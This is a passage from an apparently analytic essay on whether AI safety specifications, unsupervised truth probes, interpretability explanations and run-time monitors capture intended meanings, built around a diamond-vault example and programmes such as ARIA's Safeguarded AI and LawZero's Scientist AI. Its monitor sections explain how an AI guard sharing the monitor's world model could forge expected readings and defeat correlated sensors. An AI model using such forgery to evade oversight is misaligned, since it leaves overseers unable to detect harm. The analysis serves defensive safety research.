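The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is zero when either probability is 0, so it penalizes a probe that outputs 0.5 for everything. To get a single answer, we average p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), and count anything above 0.5 as "yes".

Let h be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, such as 1 if the question has an even number of letters and 0 otherwise. Suppose a probe outputs p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q).

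- The first term is [h(q) − (1 − (1 − h(q)))]² = [h(q) − h(q)]² = 0.
- The second term is 0 because either h(q) or 1 − h(q) is 0.
- The averaged answer is [h(q) + h(q)]/2 = h(q).

The loss is therefore zero, its minimum, and the probe's answers exactly match h. A probe that counts letters can achieve the same loss as one that tracks truth.

A second theorem covers imperfect probes. It uses a corrected loss because the original one favours low probabilities: a probe that always outputs the same number minimises the original loss at 0.4, not 0.5. In the corrected loss, the second term is the square of the smallest of p(x⁺), p(x⁻), 1 − p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻). If a probe outputs 0.9 and 0.2 for some question, that question adds 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 to the loss. If we replace each output with 1 minus itself, we get 0.1 and 0.8, which also add 0.02, but the answer changes from "yes" to "no". By flipping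 the outputs in this way for selected questions, we can turn any probe into one that gives any set of answers, with no change in the loss.

This resembles the permutation argument, since a test that checks only the relations among answers cannot determine the answers themselves. But permuted interpretations assign the same truth value to every sentence, whereas these probes give different answers about whether cats are mammals, so anyone who knows about cats can tell them apart. Burns and colleagues already needed a little outside knowledge to choose between a probe that is always right and one that is always wrong, because the two are equally consistent. They checked which one was right more than half the time.

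Farquhar and colleagues note that the theorems prove only that these probes exist as mathematical functions, not that training finds them or that a probe of the usual kind can compute them. The usual probe is a weighted sum, which limits the rules it can compute. For comparison, a straight line can divide three points on a sheet of paper in every possible way, provided they are not in a row, but it cannot separate one pair of diagonally opposite corners of a square from the other pair. Similarly, once there are many more questions than numbers in each list, a weighted sum cannot compute most rules.

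Training can reach more than one probe, and which one it finds depends on the wording of the prompt, the training procedure and the model. Farquhar and colleagues expect it to find whatever feature is most prominent in the model's activity. That feature might be truth, but the loss doesn't ensure that it is.

### Banana, shed and Alice

The researchers added distracting features to prompts and trained probes on the results. Most of the examples below come from Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, which had to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Besides CCS, they tried two simpler methods that also use no labels: principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the data vary most, and k-means, which sorts the data into two clusters. They ran each method 50 times from different random starting points.

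| Change to the prompt | What the methods found |
|---|---|
| None | All three usually classified the reviews correctly |
| "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, at the end | Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 per cent, which is chance. PCA and k-means tracked the added word, as did many of the CCS probes |
| "Alice thinks it is positive" or "negative", chosen at random | All three predicted Alice's opinion and not the content of the review |
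| A different task, sorting texts by topic, with examples in which Alice refuses to say "company" because she dislikes capitalism | Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer for companies. The other two methods mostly gave the true topic |

A probe trained with correct labels worked well in all of these cases, so the model still represented whether a review was positive, but the unsupervised methods picked out something else. The CCS probes in the "Banana" experiment differed only in their random starting weights, yet some tracked the added word perfectly and others did not, so chance determined what the learned predicate meant.

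The effect was not universal. T5-FLAN-XXL, which had been trained to follow instructions, was less affected by the distractions, and Alice had to repeat her opinion several times before the methods picked it up. On the topic-sorting task with "Banana" and "Shed", PCA and k-means still did well at finding the right topic. The researchers also planted the distractions themselves, and a real dataset is unlikely to have a word like "Banana" at the end of half its entries. But they found a milder version of the problem without planting anything. On a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, instructing Chinchilla to take each question literally noticeably improved the probes. This instruction should not have mattered if the probes detected what the model represents as true.

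It isn't even certain what the Alice probes had learned. Farquhar and colleagues note in a footnote that a probe could get the same results by checking whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matches the word at the end of the text. In this experiment, "Alice thinks so" and "the two words match" always give the same answer. This resembles the problem of Quine's translator, who cannot choose between "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part". But a researcher could test the two explanations here by writing a new prompt in which Alice says she adored the film, which uses neither word, and checking whether the probe still tracks her opinion.

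The more lasting worry is that a learned predicate could track other people's beliefs. Representing what various political groups, religions and famous people think would help a model predict text from the internet. Those beliefs can be as consistent as the truth, so adding further logical conditions to the loss would not exclude them. Burns hoped that only a few features would pass such tests, so that people could examine each one and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that so few would pass.

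This is the best experimental support for the logical diagnosis, because it shows a formal condition failing to select the intended meaning for reasons that a better formula may not fix. But the rival meanings are ordinary ones with different consequences. For example, a probe that reports what Alice thinks gives wrong answers whenever Alice is wrong.

### Sycophancy, politics and questions without answers

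Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a wider range of methods on more natural distractions. Besides methods that use no labels, they tried easy-to-hard generalisation, which means training a probe on labelled examples of an easy task in the hope that it will work on a harder one. Their easy task was judging which of two numbers is larger.

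One experiment used school mathematics problems, each with a correct and an incorrect solution. The researchers added a distracting feature to one of the two solutions, chosen at random. Using Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small language model, they measured how well each method identified the correct solution.

| Feature added to a random solution | Change in accuracy for most methods |
|---|---|
| A character in the prompt agrees with it | Fell by more than 10 percentage points |
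| Extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops | Stayed within 5 points |
| Past or future tense instead of present | Stayed within 2 points |

These differences matter for choosing between the two diagnoses. Agreement, punctuation and tense are all yes-or-no features, so for CCS the theorem applies equally to all three, and each can reach the lowest possible loss. If the failures occurred simply because rival solutions exist, we would expect the three features to do similar damage. Canavan and colleagues suggest instead that agreement is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense, which is an empirical property of the model that logic could not have predicted.

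Two further datasets had naturally occurring rival features. One consists of political statements from a fact-checking website, each labeled for accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked about political leaning, every method's answers matched the leaning better than the accuracy. When it asked about accuracy, nearly all of them still matched the leaning better, and the exceptions were methods that combined many PCA probes. The other dataset consists of comments from a news site. Even when the prompt asked about sexual explicitness, most methods detected toxicity about as well or better. A prompt that a human reader would find clear therefore did not determine what the resulting predicate meant.

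The researchers also mixed the mathematics problems with political claims about what ought to be done, which have no agreed answer. A good method would give confident scores to the mathematics and middling scores to the politics. They measured the share of the variation in scores that came from the mathematics. A share of 50 per cent would mean that a method was equally confident about both. No method reached 60 per cent, even with the larger Llama 3.1 70B. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), the team's summary, adds that one method classified all the liberal answers as correct.

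A specification can leave some cases open, such as whether an identical replacement diamond would satisfy the owner. An engineer might hope that a learned predicate would give low-confidence outputs in such cases, so that a monitor could refer them to a person. These results suggest that its confidence may be as high as in any other case, even when the question has no determinate answer.

Labels from an easier task sometimes helped. Another experiment tested how well methods could tell malicious computer commands from safe ones when all or nearly all of the training examples were safe. The score was the probability that a method rates a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so guessing gives 0.5. The easy-to-hard probe, trained to tell which numbers are larger, scored 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B, and no other method exceeded 0.75. With the smaller Llama model, the probe scored only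 0.67. Its success on such a different task suggests that the larger model has something like a general representation of truth. But this is only one result, and the same kind of probe was among the methods that confused accuracy with political leaning.

Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and current models are far more capable. Canavan and colleagues also did not test methods that retrain the whole model, and they concede that mixing arithmetic with politics is unrealistic. Their results do not show how often a predicate in a real safety system would go wrong, but they do highlight a difficulty. People most need unsupervised methods where they have no correct labels, and without those labels nobody would notice the failure until it caused harm.

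### Many explanations of one network

As a remedy, the critic who described scrambled dictionaries proposed training the reporter on the answers of experts in mechanistic interpretability, who study how networks compute their outputs, and keeping a record of how each part of the network developed. The reporter's answers would then have to fit the network's actual structure. This depends on whether the experts can find out what the parts of a network mean, and two recent papers found that the field's standard tests leave a great deal of freedom in how to interpret those parts.

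Causal abstraction is a popular way to show that a network carries out a particular algorithm. For example, a language model may read that Juana and Kristi came across a mango in a bar, then complete "Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". One possible algorithm records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA, then uses this record to choose a name. To test whether the network uses this algorithm, researchers apply an alignment map, a reversible function that rearranges the network's activity so that the record appears in one identifiable place. They then replace the record with one from another sentence and check whether the prediction changes as the algorithm implies.

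Most researchers allow only linear alignment maps, which roughly speaking can rotate the activity but not bend it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without this restriction. They proved that any network then implements any algorithm for its task, given five assumptions:

- There are at most countably many possible inputs.
- No two inputs produce the same activity in any layer.
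- Every output is reachable from some activity in each layer.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network gives the right outputs for the task.

The result depends largely on the second assumption. If a layer's activity identifies the input, then a complicated enough map can use it to compute anything the algorithm would compute from that input, even if the network itself doesn't compute it. This is close to Newman's objection to Russell, because an alignment map is a bijection, and an unrestricted bijection can be used to find almost any pattern in a network.

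Sutter and colleagues confirmed this on language models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. Only the larger models learned to predict the right name, but flexible maps could align the algorithm with models of every size. The alignment was perfect even for untrained models with random weights. The theorem proves only that such a map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. In these experiments, though, the researchers did learn such maps and tested them on sentences held back from training.

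The results also show that simpler and simpler maps were enough to align the largest model with the algorithm as training progressed. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only when the model was fully trained. So a map's success is evidence about what the model has learned only if the map is simple. Simplicity plays a role here like that of naturalness in Lewis's account of reference. But Sutter and colleagues complain that nobody has a principled way to decide how simple a map must be, and some features of real networks do seem to need non-linear maps.

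In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted rival explanations. They trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could list all its possible circuits, meaning the parts of the network that might compute XOR.

They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. These circuits had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each, for a total of 45,543. A different method starts from an algorithm and looks for it in the network. With just two candidate algorithms, it found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. One algorithm for XOR checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. The two always give the same output but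 use different steps.

As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, at least up to four functions, presumably because the network had less spare capacity.

It is less clear that this matters for safety. XOR has only four possible inputs, and each explanation gives the right output for all four, so an owner who cares only about a guard's behaviour could use any of them. Méloux and colleagues accept that someone might reasonably want an explanation only to help predict and control the network. The choice of explanation would matter if an engineer deleted part of a network because it was idle according to one explanation, or relied on an explanation to predict how the network would respond to a new kind of input.

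The tests are also lenient, because a circuit passes if it can compute XOR by itself, even if the complete network relies on other parts. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests, requiring causal evidence that the excluded parts make no difference. Such tests would probably eliminate many of the 45,543 explanations, though nobody knows whether only one would remain. Méloux and colleagues compare the situation with classical mechanics, which physicists can formulate in two ways that describe different quantities but make identical predictions.

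*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes a real dispute of this kind. Two peer-reviewed studies gave conflicting explanations of how a network performs the same task. A third study found that each explanation was partly correct and that the two studies' methods had prevented a direct comparison. More research thus resolved at least some of the disagreement. We should expect that if the original evidence was too thin, but not if there was no fact to discover.

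### When data pick out a hidden variable

Statisticians have a precise version of this question, called identifiability. A hidden variable is identifiable if the observable data and stated assumptions allow only one account of it, perhaps apart from trivial changes such as renaming its values. Identifiability depends heavily on the assumptions, as a small example shows.

Suppose that two independent hidden quantities, a and b, produce everything we observe, and that each follows the standard bell curve. We can define two mixtures of them:

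u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2

u and v also follow the standard bell curve and are independent of each other. We can recover a and b from them, since a = (u + v)/√2 and b = (u − v)/√2. We can therefore rewrite any theory of how a and b produce the observations as a theory about u and v with the same predictions. If a is the weight of the diamond and b is the brightness of the lamp, then u is a blend of the two, and a learner would have no reason to prefer one description to the other, however much data it had.

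Now suppose a and b are coin flips, each equal to +1 or −1. Exactly one of the mixtures is then 0, v if the coins match and u if they differ. The mixtures are no longer independent, because we can tell from u whether v is 0. A learner that looks for independent hidden quantities can reject the mixtures, and it will recover a and b up to their order and signs, provided the observations are weighted sums of a and b.

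Whether learners can find the intended variables therefore depends on the structure of the world and on what we can assume about it. Farquhar and colleagues compare their theorem with Locatello and colleagues' 2019 finding that learners apparently cannot recover separate underlying factors without supervision. Méloux and colleagues warn that the assumptions needed for identifiability may be unrealistically strong.

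John Wentworth and David Lorell are more optimistic. They study when two learners with different internal concepts must nevertheless agree on a hidden variable. Their central notion is a natural latent. In its simplest form, a variable Λ is a natural latent for two observations X₁ and X₂ if it meets two conditions:

- Once we know Λ, learning X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂.
- We can work out Λ from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

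Suppose a vault has a camera and a scale, each with its own random noise, and nobody tampers with them. Whether the diamond is present is a natural latent, because it explains why the two readings are correlated and we can infer it from either one.

Any two natural latents for the same observations contain the same information. To prove this, let Λ and Λ′ be natural latents. By the second condition, we can calculate Λ′ from either X₁ or X₂ alone. By the first condition, X₁ and X₂ are independent once we fix the value of Λ, so the two calculations of Λ′ are independent too. But they always give the same result, and two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies. So Λ determines Λ′, and by the same argument Λ′ determines Λ. Wentworth and Lorell also prove a version for variables that meet the conditions only approximately.

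The theorem on natural latents limits scrambled dictionaries. If two learners make the same predictions about the observations, and each uses a natural latent to explain them, then one learner's latent is a relabelling of the other's. But the theorem does not guarantee that a natural latent exists or that a trained network will use one.

It also gives the wrong answer when someone tampers with the sensors. Suppose the vault may hold the diamond, nothing, or the screen and lump of glass that produce the same readings as the diamond. We must be able to work out a natural latent from the readings, so it has the same value for the diamond as for the fakes. The natural latent here is therefore "the sensors indicate a diamond", not "the diamond is present". Two learners would be sure to agree on it, but a thief could still fool both by swapping the diamond for the fakes.

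### Two networks that agree

Experiments provide evidence that separately trained networks end up with similar structures. An embedding is a list of numbers that a network produces for a piece of text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Different networks produce lists of different lengths, and the individual numbers have no common meaning. Rishi Jha and colleagues nevertheless showed in 2025 that a program can learn to translate one network's embeddings into another's without being given both networks' embeddings for any text.

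A triangle shows how translation without paired examples can be possible. Suppose two people each draw the same three towns as unlabeled dots. If the distances between the towns are 3, 4 and 5 miles, there is only one way to match the dots in the two drawings so that all the distances agree. If the towns are all the same distance apart, there are six ways. Translation without paired examples works if the arrangement of meanings is irregular enough, and in human language it apparently is.

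This counts against a strong form of the logical diagnosis, according to which a network's internal structure does little to constrain how we interpret it. If that were so, we would not expect the translator to match one network's embedding of a text about diamonds with the other's. The permutation theorem still holds, because it lets us reinterpret the distance relation along with the dots. But the translator keeps distance fixed, and fixing even one relation rules out most rival interpretations, as in the shelf example.

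But matching the two sheets does not show which towns they represent. A triangle with sides in the ratio 3 to 4 to 5 could also represent three stars or three people in a room, and a second copy would not rule these out. Similarly, if a region of one network's embeddings corresponds to a region of another's, we know that the two networks sort texts in similar ways. To know that the region concerns diamonds, we need some connection between at least one network and diamonds, such as the history of the texts it learned from or tests on real stones. That connection would be equally good evidence without the second network.

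Agreement between networks can still be evidence, but how strong it is depends on whether their errors are independent. Suppose two guards each wrongly report that the diamond is present on one day in a hundred. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on the same day only once in 10,000 days. If both learned from the same camera and are fooled by the same photograph in front of the lens, both will be wrong on one day in a hundred, and their agreement adds no evidence. Networks trained on much the same internet text are more like the second pair. They may have similar structures because they have learned how the world is, or because they have learned what people write about it.

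Translation can also carry a predicate's connection to the world from one network to another. If engineers have tested a "diamond" predicate on one network against real vaults, they could translate it for a second network and avoid most of the labelling. They would also copy its mistakes, so a predicate that responds to pictures of diamonds in the first network will probably respond to them in the second.

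## Would the two diagnoses call for different safeguards?

A designer can spend a limited budget on sensors, the world model, labelled examples or the wording of the specification. Someone who accepts the engineering diagnosis will spend it on whichever is weakest. It is less clear what someone who accepts the logical diagnosis should do, since on that view anything they add will also need interpreting. To find out whether the two would build different vaults, we can take the faults that might make a guarantee misleading and ask how anyone would notice them.

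### Five faults

| Fault | Symptom | Test that could reveal it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unintended structure | A true requirement has no proof, or a program that searches for a structure returns an absurd one | Construct the structure that blocks the proof and examine it | Add an axiom that excludes it, such as induction, or use model checking on a finite graph of states |
| Permuted interpretation | None | None | None |
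| Mis-modelling | The guard does what its designers specified and the diamond disappears anyway | Measure what the world model assumes, such as how long it takes to drill through the wall | Correct the world model, or widen it until it allows for everything that can happen |
| Observation tampering | The readings are normal but the diamond is missing | Open the vault, or consult a sensor that the thief could not reach | Protect the sensors, add independent ones, and inspect without warning |
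| Wrongly learned predicate | The network matches its labels but gives wrong answers in unfamiliar cases | Try cases where the possible meanings come apart, such as a glass replica | Label those cases and retrain, or refer them to a person |

No test can reveal a permuted interpretation, because the result of any test is a sentence, such as "the lamp came on", and the permutation preserves its truth value. For the same reason, nobody could tell whether a remedy had worked. Protecting the diamond doesn't require a remedy, so even a designer who agrees with Quine that the symbols have no determinate reference has no reason to change the vault.

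For some other faults, a test exists but nobody can carry it out in time. Someone can open a vault in a minute, but finding out whether a medicine does harm after twenty years takes twenty years. A learned predicate is also hard to test when people don't know the right answers, as with probes trained without labels. In both cases the designer lacks evidence, and can either look for evidence that is easier to get or use the system only where evidence is available.

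The diagnoses do call for different actions when the owner's intentions are unsettled, as they may be if a thief swaps the stone for another of the same size and cut. An engineer who mistakes this for missing evidence may buy better sensors or collect thousands of labels to find a fact that doesn't exist. The owner has to decide what they want, and the engineer has to write that decision into the specification.

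The opposite mistake, settling by definition something that needs to be measured, is more dangerous. Suppose an engineer gives up on working out what "the diamond is present" really means and stipulates that it means the lamp on the scale is lit. The specification is now precise, but a thief can satisfy it by replacing the diamond with a lump of glass.

### How a run-time monitor works

Ammann describes a design with a main controller, a run-time monitor and a backup controller, in which engineers certify the behaviour of all three together. In the vault, it could work as follows:

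1. The monitor keeps a list of the states that the vault could be in, given everything observed so far.
2. The main controller chooses an action, such as unlocking the outer door for a cleaner.
3. The monitor uses the world model to calculate which observations could follow, and how probable they are.
4. The sensors deliver their actual readings.
5. If the readings are among those expected, the monitor removes any states that they rule out, and the cycle starts again. Otherwise it hands control to the backup, which might simply lock every door and call a person.

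Someone has to choose how large a mismatch should trigger the alarm. Suppose the diamond weighs 20 grams and the scale's random error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 grams. If the monitor takes a reading every minute and raises the alarm at a difference of 0.4 grams, it will give a false alarm about once every 11 days. At 0.5 grams, it will give one about every three years, but a thief's replica no longer has to match the diamond's weight as closely.

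An alarm suggests that the world model is wrong, so a proof that the backup is safe may also fail if it relies on the same model. A good backup therefore relies on fewer assumptions. Locking the doors, for example, requires little more than working bolts, although it would be a bad response to a fire with the cleaner inside. The switch to the backup must also come early enough. At Warsaw, an alarm nine seconds after touchdown would have been too late to recover the 755 metres of runway the plane had already used.

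The guarantee is that, if the world model is right, the guard is safe to the stated probability. A monitor gathers evidence about whether the model is right, so needing one doesn't make the guarantee worthless.

### The blind spot

Let h be the full record of actions and observations so far. The monitor's verdict is some function f(h). Suppose the diamond is in place on an ordinary day, the record is h, and the verdict is "no alarm". If a thief takes the diamond but supplies the same observations, the record is still h, so the verdict is still "no alarm". This holds for any f, so a faster computer or a better way of comparing predictions with readings would make no difference.

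Real sensors are noisy, so we need a version with probabilities. Let α be the probability of a false alarm on an honest day. Let δ be the largest difference that tampering makes to the probability of any set of records. The records that trigger the alarm are one such set, so

probability of an alarm during tampering ≤ α + δ.

When forgeries are perfect, δ is 0, and a monitor that gives a false alarm on 1 per cent of honest days will catch 1 per cent of them by chance. For the monitor to catch 90 per cent of forgeries at that false-alarm rate, δ must be at least 0.89, so the forgeries must be quite crude.

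Forging a monitor's readings requires knowing which readings are expected. An AI guard that uses the same world model as the monitor can calculate them. If its designers also lower its score whenever the alarm goes off, a search for high-scoring plans will favour those that produce the expected readings, including plans that forge them.

However, the blind spot can also arise without a thief. In Jackson's lift, the only sensor comes on before the car starts to brake, so a worn brake doesn't change the reading. A monitor that relied on this sensor would raise no alarm while passengers tripped. A second sensor at floor level would show that the car had stopped 3.75 inches too high.

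Accurate prediction can also hide a loss of information. In *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, Zou (2026) argues that learned world models often leave out the operating assumptions and limits on which safety claims depend. Zou's example is a self-driving vehicle that engineers have validated for certain weather and sensor conditions. A network trained on many foggy journeys might predict the next grey frame very well. A monitor that only compared predictions with observations would then raise no alarm, even though the camera could no longer show a pedestrian. The monitor therefore needs a separate check on whether each sensor can still detect what the safety claim is about.

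To make forgery harder, a device in the vault could turn the plinth through a random angle, and the monitor could check whether the diamond in the image turns too. An old recording would fail this check, but a live computer-generated image could pass if whoever controls it learns the angle in time. The device therefore has to keep the angle secret from the guard.

### What independent sensors add

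Suppose the vault has a camera, a scale and an X-ray scanner, and a thief has a one in ten chance of fooling each. If these chances are independent and any one sensor can raise the alarm, the thief has a one in 1,000 chance of fooling all three.

Now suppose that all three feeds pass through the same computer, and the thief has a 2 per cent chance of taking control of it. The chance of an undetected theft becomes

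0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 ≈ 0.021,

which is 21 times as high. A fourth sensor connected to the same computer would reduce it only to 0.0201. The owner would do much better to spend the money on separate computers.

Shared wiring is only one reason sensors fail together. The same technician may service them all, or all their alarm settings may depend on one wrong entry in the world model. A capable AI system that plans around all the sensors can also make them fail together, and a figure of one in 1,000 based on ordinary thieves would not apply to it.

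More sensors also bring more false alarms. If each sensor gives one on 1 per cent of days, the three will give about 11 a year. The owner could require two sensors to agree before the alarm sounds. If the false alarms are independent, this reduces them to about one every nine years. But a thief then needs to fool only two of the three sensors, and even with separate computers the chance of that is 2.8 per cent.

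Adding sensors increases the number of permuted interpretations. The shelf with four named objects had 24, including the intended one. If we add a scale to the domain and name it, there are 120. By that count, each new sensor makes the specification less determinate, even though it makes the diamond harder to steal. We therefore can't judge how safe the vault is by counting permuted interpretations.

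### Safeguarded AI in 2026

By mid-2026, ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme had moved away from the general gatekeeper it first planned. Ammann says this was partly because timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA redirected the £18 million meant for machine learning, dropped a planned second round of funding for applications in physical systems, and turned to cybersecurity first. A funding call that closed on 1 July 2026 invited some teams to build and verify security-critical components and others to carry out adversarial evaluation. Ammann took over as director from Dalrymple, who became a technical adviser. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

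The programme relies mostly on people to connect formal terms to the world. Its toolkit is supposed to help them put their goals into words, move between informal intentions and formal specifications, and see edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. The planned modelling languages will have a precise formal semantics that determines which mathematical states satisfy a sentence. The programme leaves human auditors and run-time monitoring to check whether those states correspond to a real power grid. Ammann also asks how an outsider can know that a proof is about the system in question and not another one. That is a matter of evidence, and she points to existing work on supply-chain security and confidential computing.

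Starting with cybersecurity makes the problem of interpretation easier because terms such as "memory address" and "access permission", unlike "harm", have exact definitions in a computer's design. The seL4 microkernel, the verified core of an operating system, is a good precedent. In a project run by the American research agency DARPA, it withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. More successes like this would be strong evidence that proofs can protect software, but little evidence that a learned predicate for "harm" has the right meaning.

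For climate models and other scientific work, Ammann suggests that the aim of verification may have to shift from correctness to consistency. Consistency is much easier to achieve. Putnam's construction starts from it, and a consistent climate model can still be badly wrong about the climate. Checking consistency would help find contradictions between parts of a large model, but a certificate of consistency would be a weak basis for a safety guarantee.

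### Scientist AI and statements as variables

LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025, relies more on training. Its planned system, Scientist AI, is the probability estimator that Bengio and colleagues propose. In this system, each valid statement in ordinary language names a true-or-false variable.

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes training data that separate facts from what people say. Direct measurements, the outputs of executed code and proven mathematical results count as facts. Everything else is recorded as who said what, where and when. If a caretaker writes "The diamond is in the vault", the data record only that the caretaker wrote this. The statement itself becomes a latent variable, an unobserved value that the system's predictor has to estimate. Bengio and colleagues require the system to include this variable among its possible explanations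 for why the caretaker wrote the sentence.

Bengio and colleagues use what they call semantic anchoring to explain why the variable is about the diamond and not the camera's picture of it. The same words name the latent variable and the content of people's claims, so using one representation for both compresses the data most efficiently. That representation must also fit the rest of the evidence. If the variable actually meant "the camera shows a diamond", it would need exceptions for every case where someone weighed the stone or found a screen. Those exceptions would make the explanation longer, and the system's prior assumptions favour short explanations. This preference plays roughly the role that Lewis gave to natural properties.

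The argument is reasonable where the data can distinguish the two readings. Records of thefts that people later discovered behind a screen would be strong evidence against the camera reading. But records of a kind of forgery that nobody has ever discovered fit both readings. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their design only partly solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

They have a second safeguard for doubts that remain. The predictor should represent ambiguity as uncertainty, so that a dangerous reading raises its estimated probability of harm, p. A guardrail compares the log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), with and without a proposed output, and blocks the output if the increase reaches a set threshold.

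Suppose an AI agent proposes to switch off the vault's alarm for an hour, and the harm to avoid is "losing the diamond". On the intended reading, the probability of harm is 20 per cent. On the reading "the camera stops showing a diamond", it is 0.1 per cent, the same as if the agent did nothing. If the predictor assigns probability w to the intended reading, its estimate of harm is 0.2w + 0.001(1 − w).

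| Probability of the intended reading | Estimated probability of harm | Increase in log-odds | Result with a threshold of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4.7 | Blocked |
| 10% | 2.1% | 3.1 | Blocked |
| 0.1% | 0.12% | 0.2 | Allowed |

The guardrail still works when the predictor gives the intended reading a low probability, but it fails when that probability is close to zero. Bengio and colleagues therefore need to assume that the system does not confidently rule out the intended reading without good evidence.

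This safeguard is useful under either diagnosis. Adding permuted readings would not change the estimate, because each gives the same probability of harm as the reading it came from. If the owner has never decided between "my grandmother's diamond" and "a diamond of that quality", the predictor can give some weight to both. There may be no fact that makes those weights correct, but they still help block plans that would be seriously harmful on either reading.

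Nobody has yet shown that a trained system behaves like this. Bengio and colleagues set out requirements for sorting the data but do not give a completed algorithm. They propose testing whether the system gives consistent answers across paraphrases and translations, and whether it distinguishes a claim from a report that someone made it. LawZero (2026) announced in July that NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components. In late November, LawZero's research page listed three papers, none of which reported results from a trained Scientist AI. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with a guardrail for other companies' AI systems.

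### What would count as evidence

If the logical diagnosis is only that permuted interpretations exist, it implies nothing about which systems will fail, so no experiment can support or refute it. A more practical version predicts that interpretations with different consequences will remain open however much evidence people collect, and that this will be the main cause of failures.

| Improvement | What the engineering diagnosis predicts | What the practical version of the logical diagnosis predicts |
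|---|---|---|
| Better sensors | Fewer undetected failures, unless a capable system learns to fool all the sensors | Little change, because people disagree about what the readings amount to |
| More varied labelled examples | Separately trained predicates increasingly agree on new cases, and inspections show that they are right | The predicates go on disagreeing, and so do the people who supply the labels |
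| More thorough audits | Investigators trace failures to false assumptions, forged readings or wrong labels | Investigators agree on all the physical facts but not on whether the system failed |

Audits would provide the clearest evidence of which diagnosis is right. If predicates keep giving conflicting results, they may just need more data, and if diamonds keep disappearing from a vault, its sensors may share a weakness. But if people with full access to the facts still can't agree on whether a specification was met, missing evidence is a less likely explanation.

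The accidents engineers have studied fit the engineering diagnosis. Nobody disputed that the Airbus had left the runway or that there were no missiles over Greenland. But people mostly investigate events that everyone recognises as failures, so disputes about meaning would be rare in accident records even if they were common elsewhere. In a fairer test, several fully informed judges would assess whether each decision in a random sample of a system's decisions, including those nobody complained about, met the specification.

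The number of disputes about meaning is also more informative than their share. Suppose a guard's decisions lead to 100 disputes a year, 95 about facts and five about what the owner meant. If better sensors settle 90 of the factual disputes, the share about meaning rises from 5% to 50%. That would make interpretation seem a much bigger problem, even though there are still only five such disputes a year. The practical version of the logical diagnosis would gain support if that number rose, or if those five disputes began to cause most of the damage, for instance because more capable systems kept finding plans that the wording was never meant to cover.
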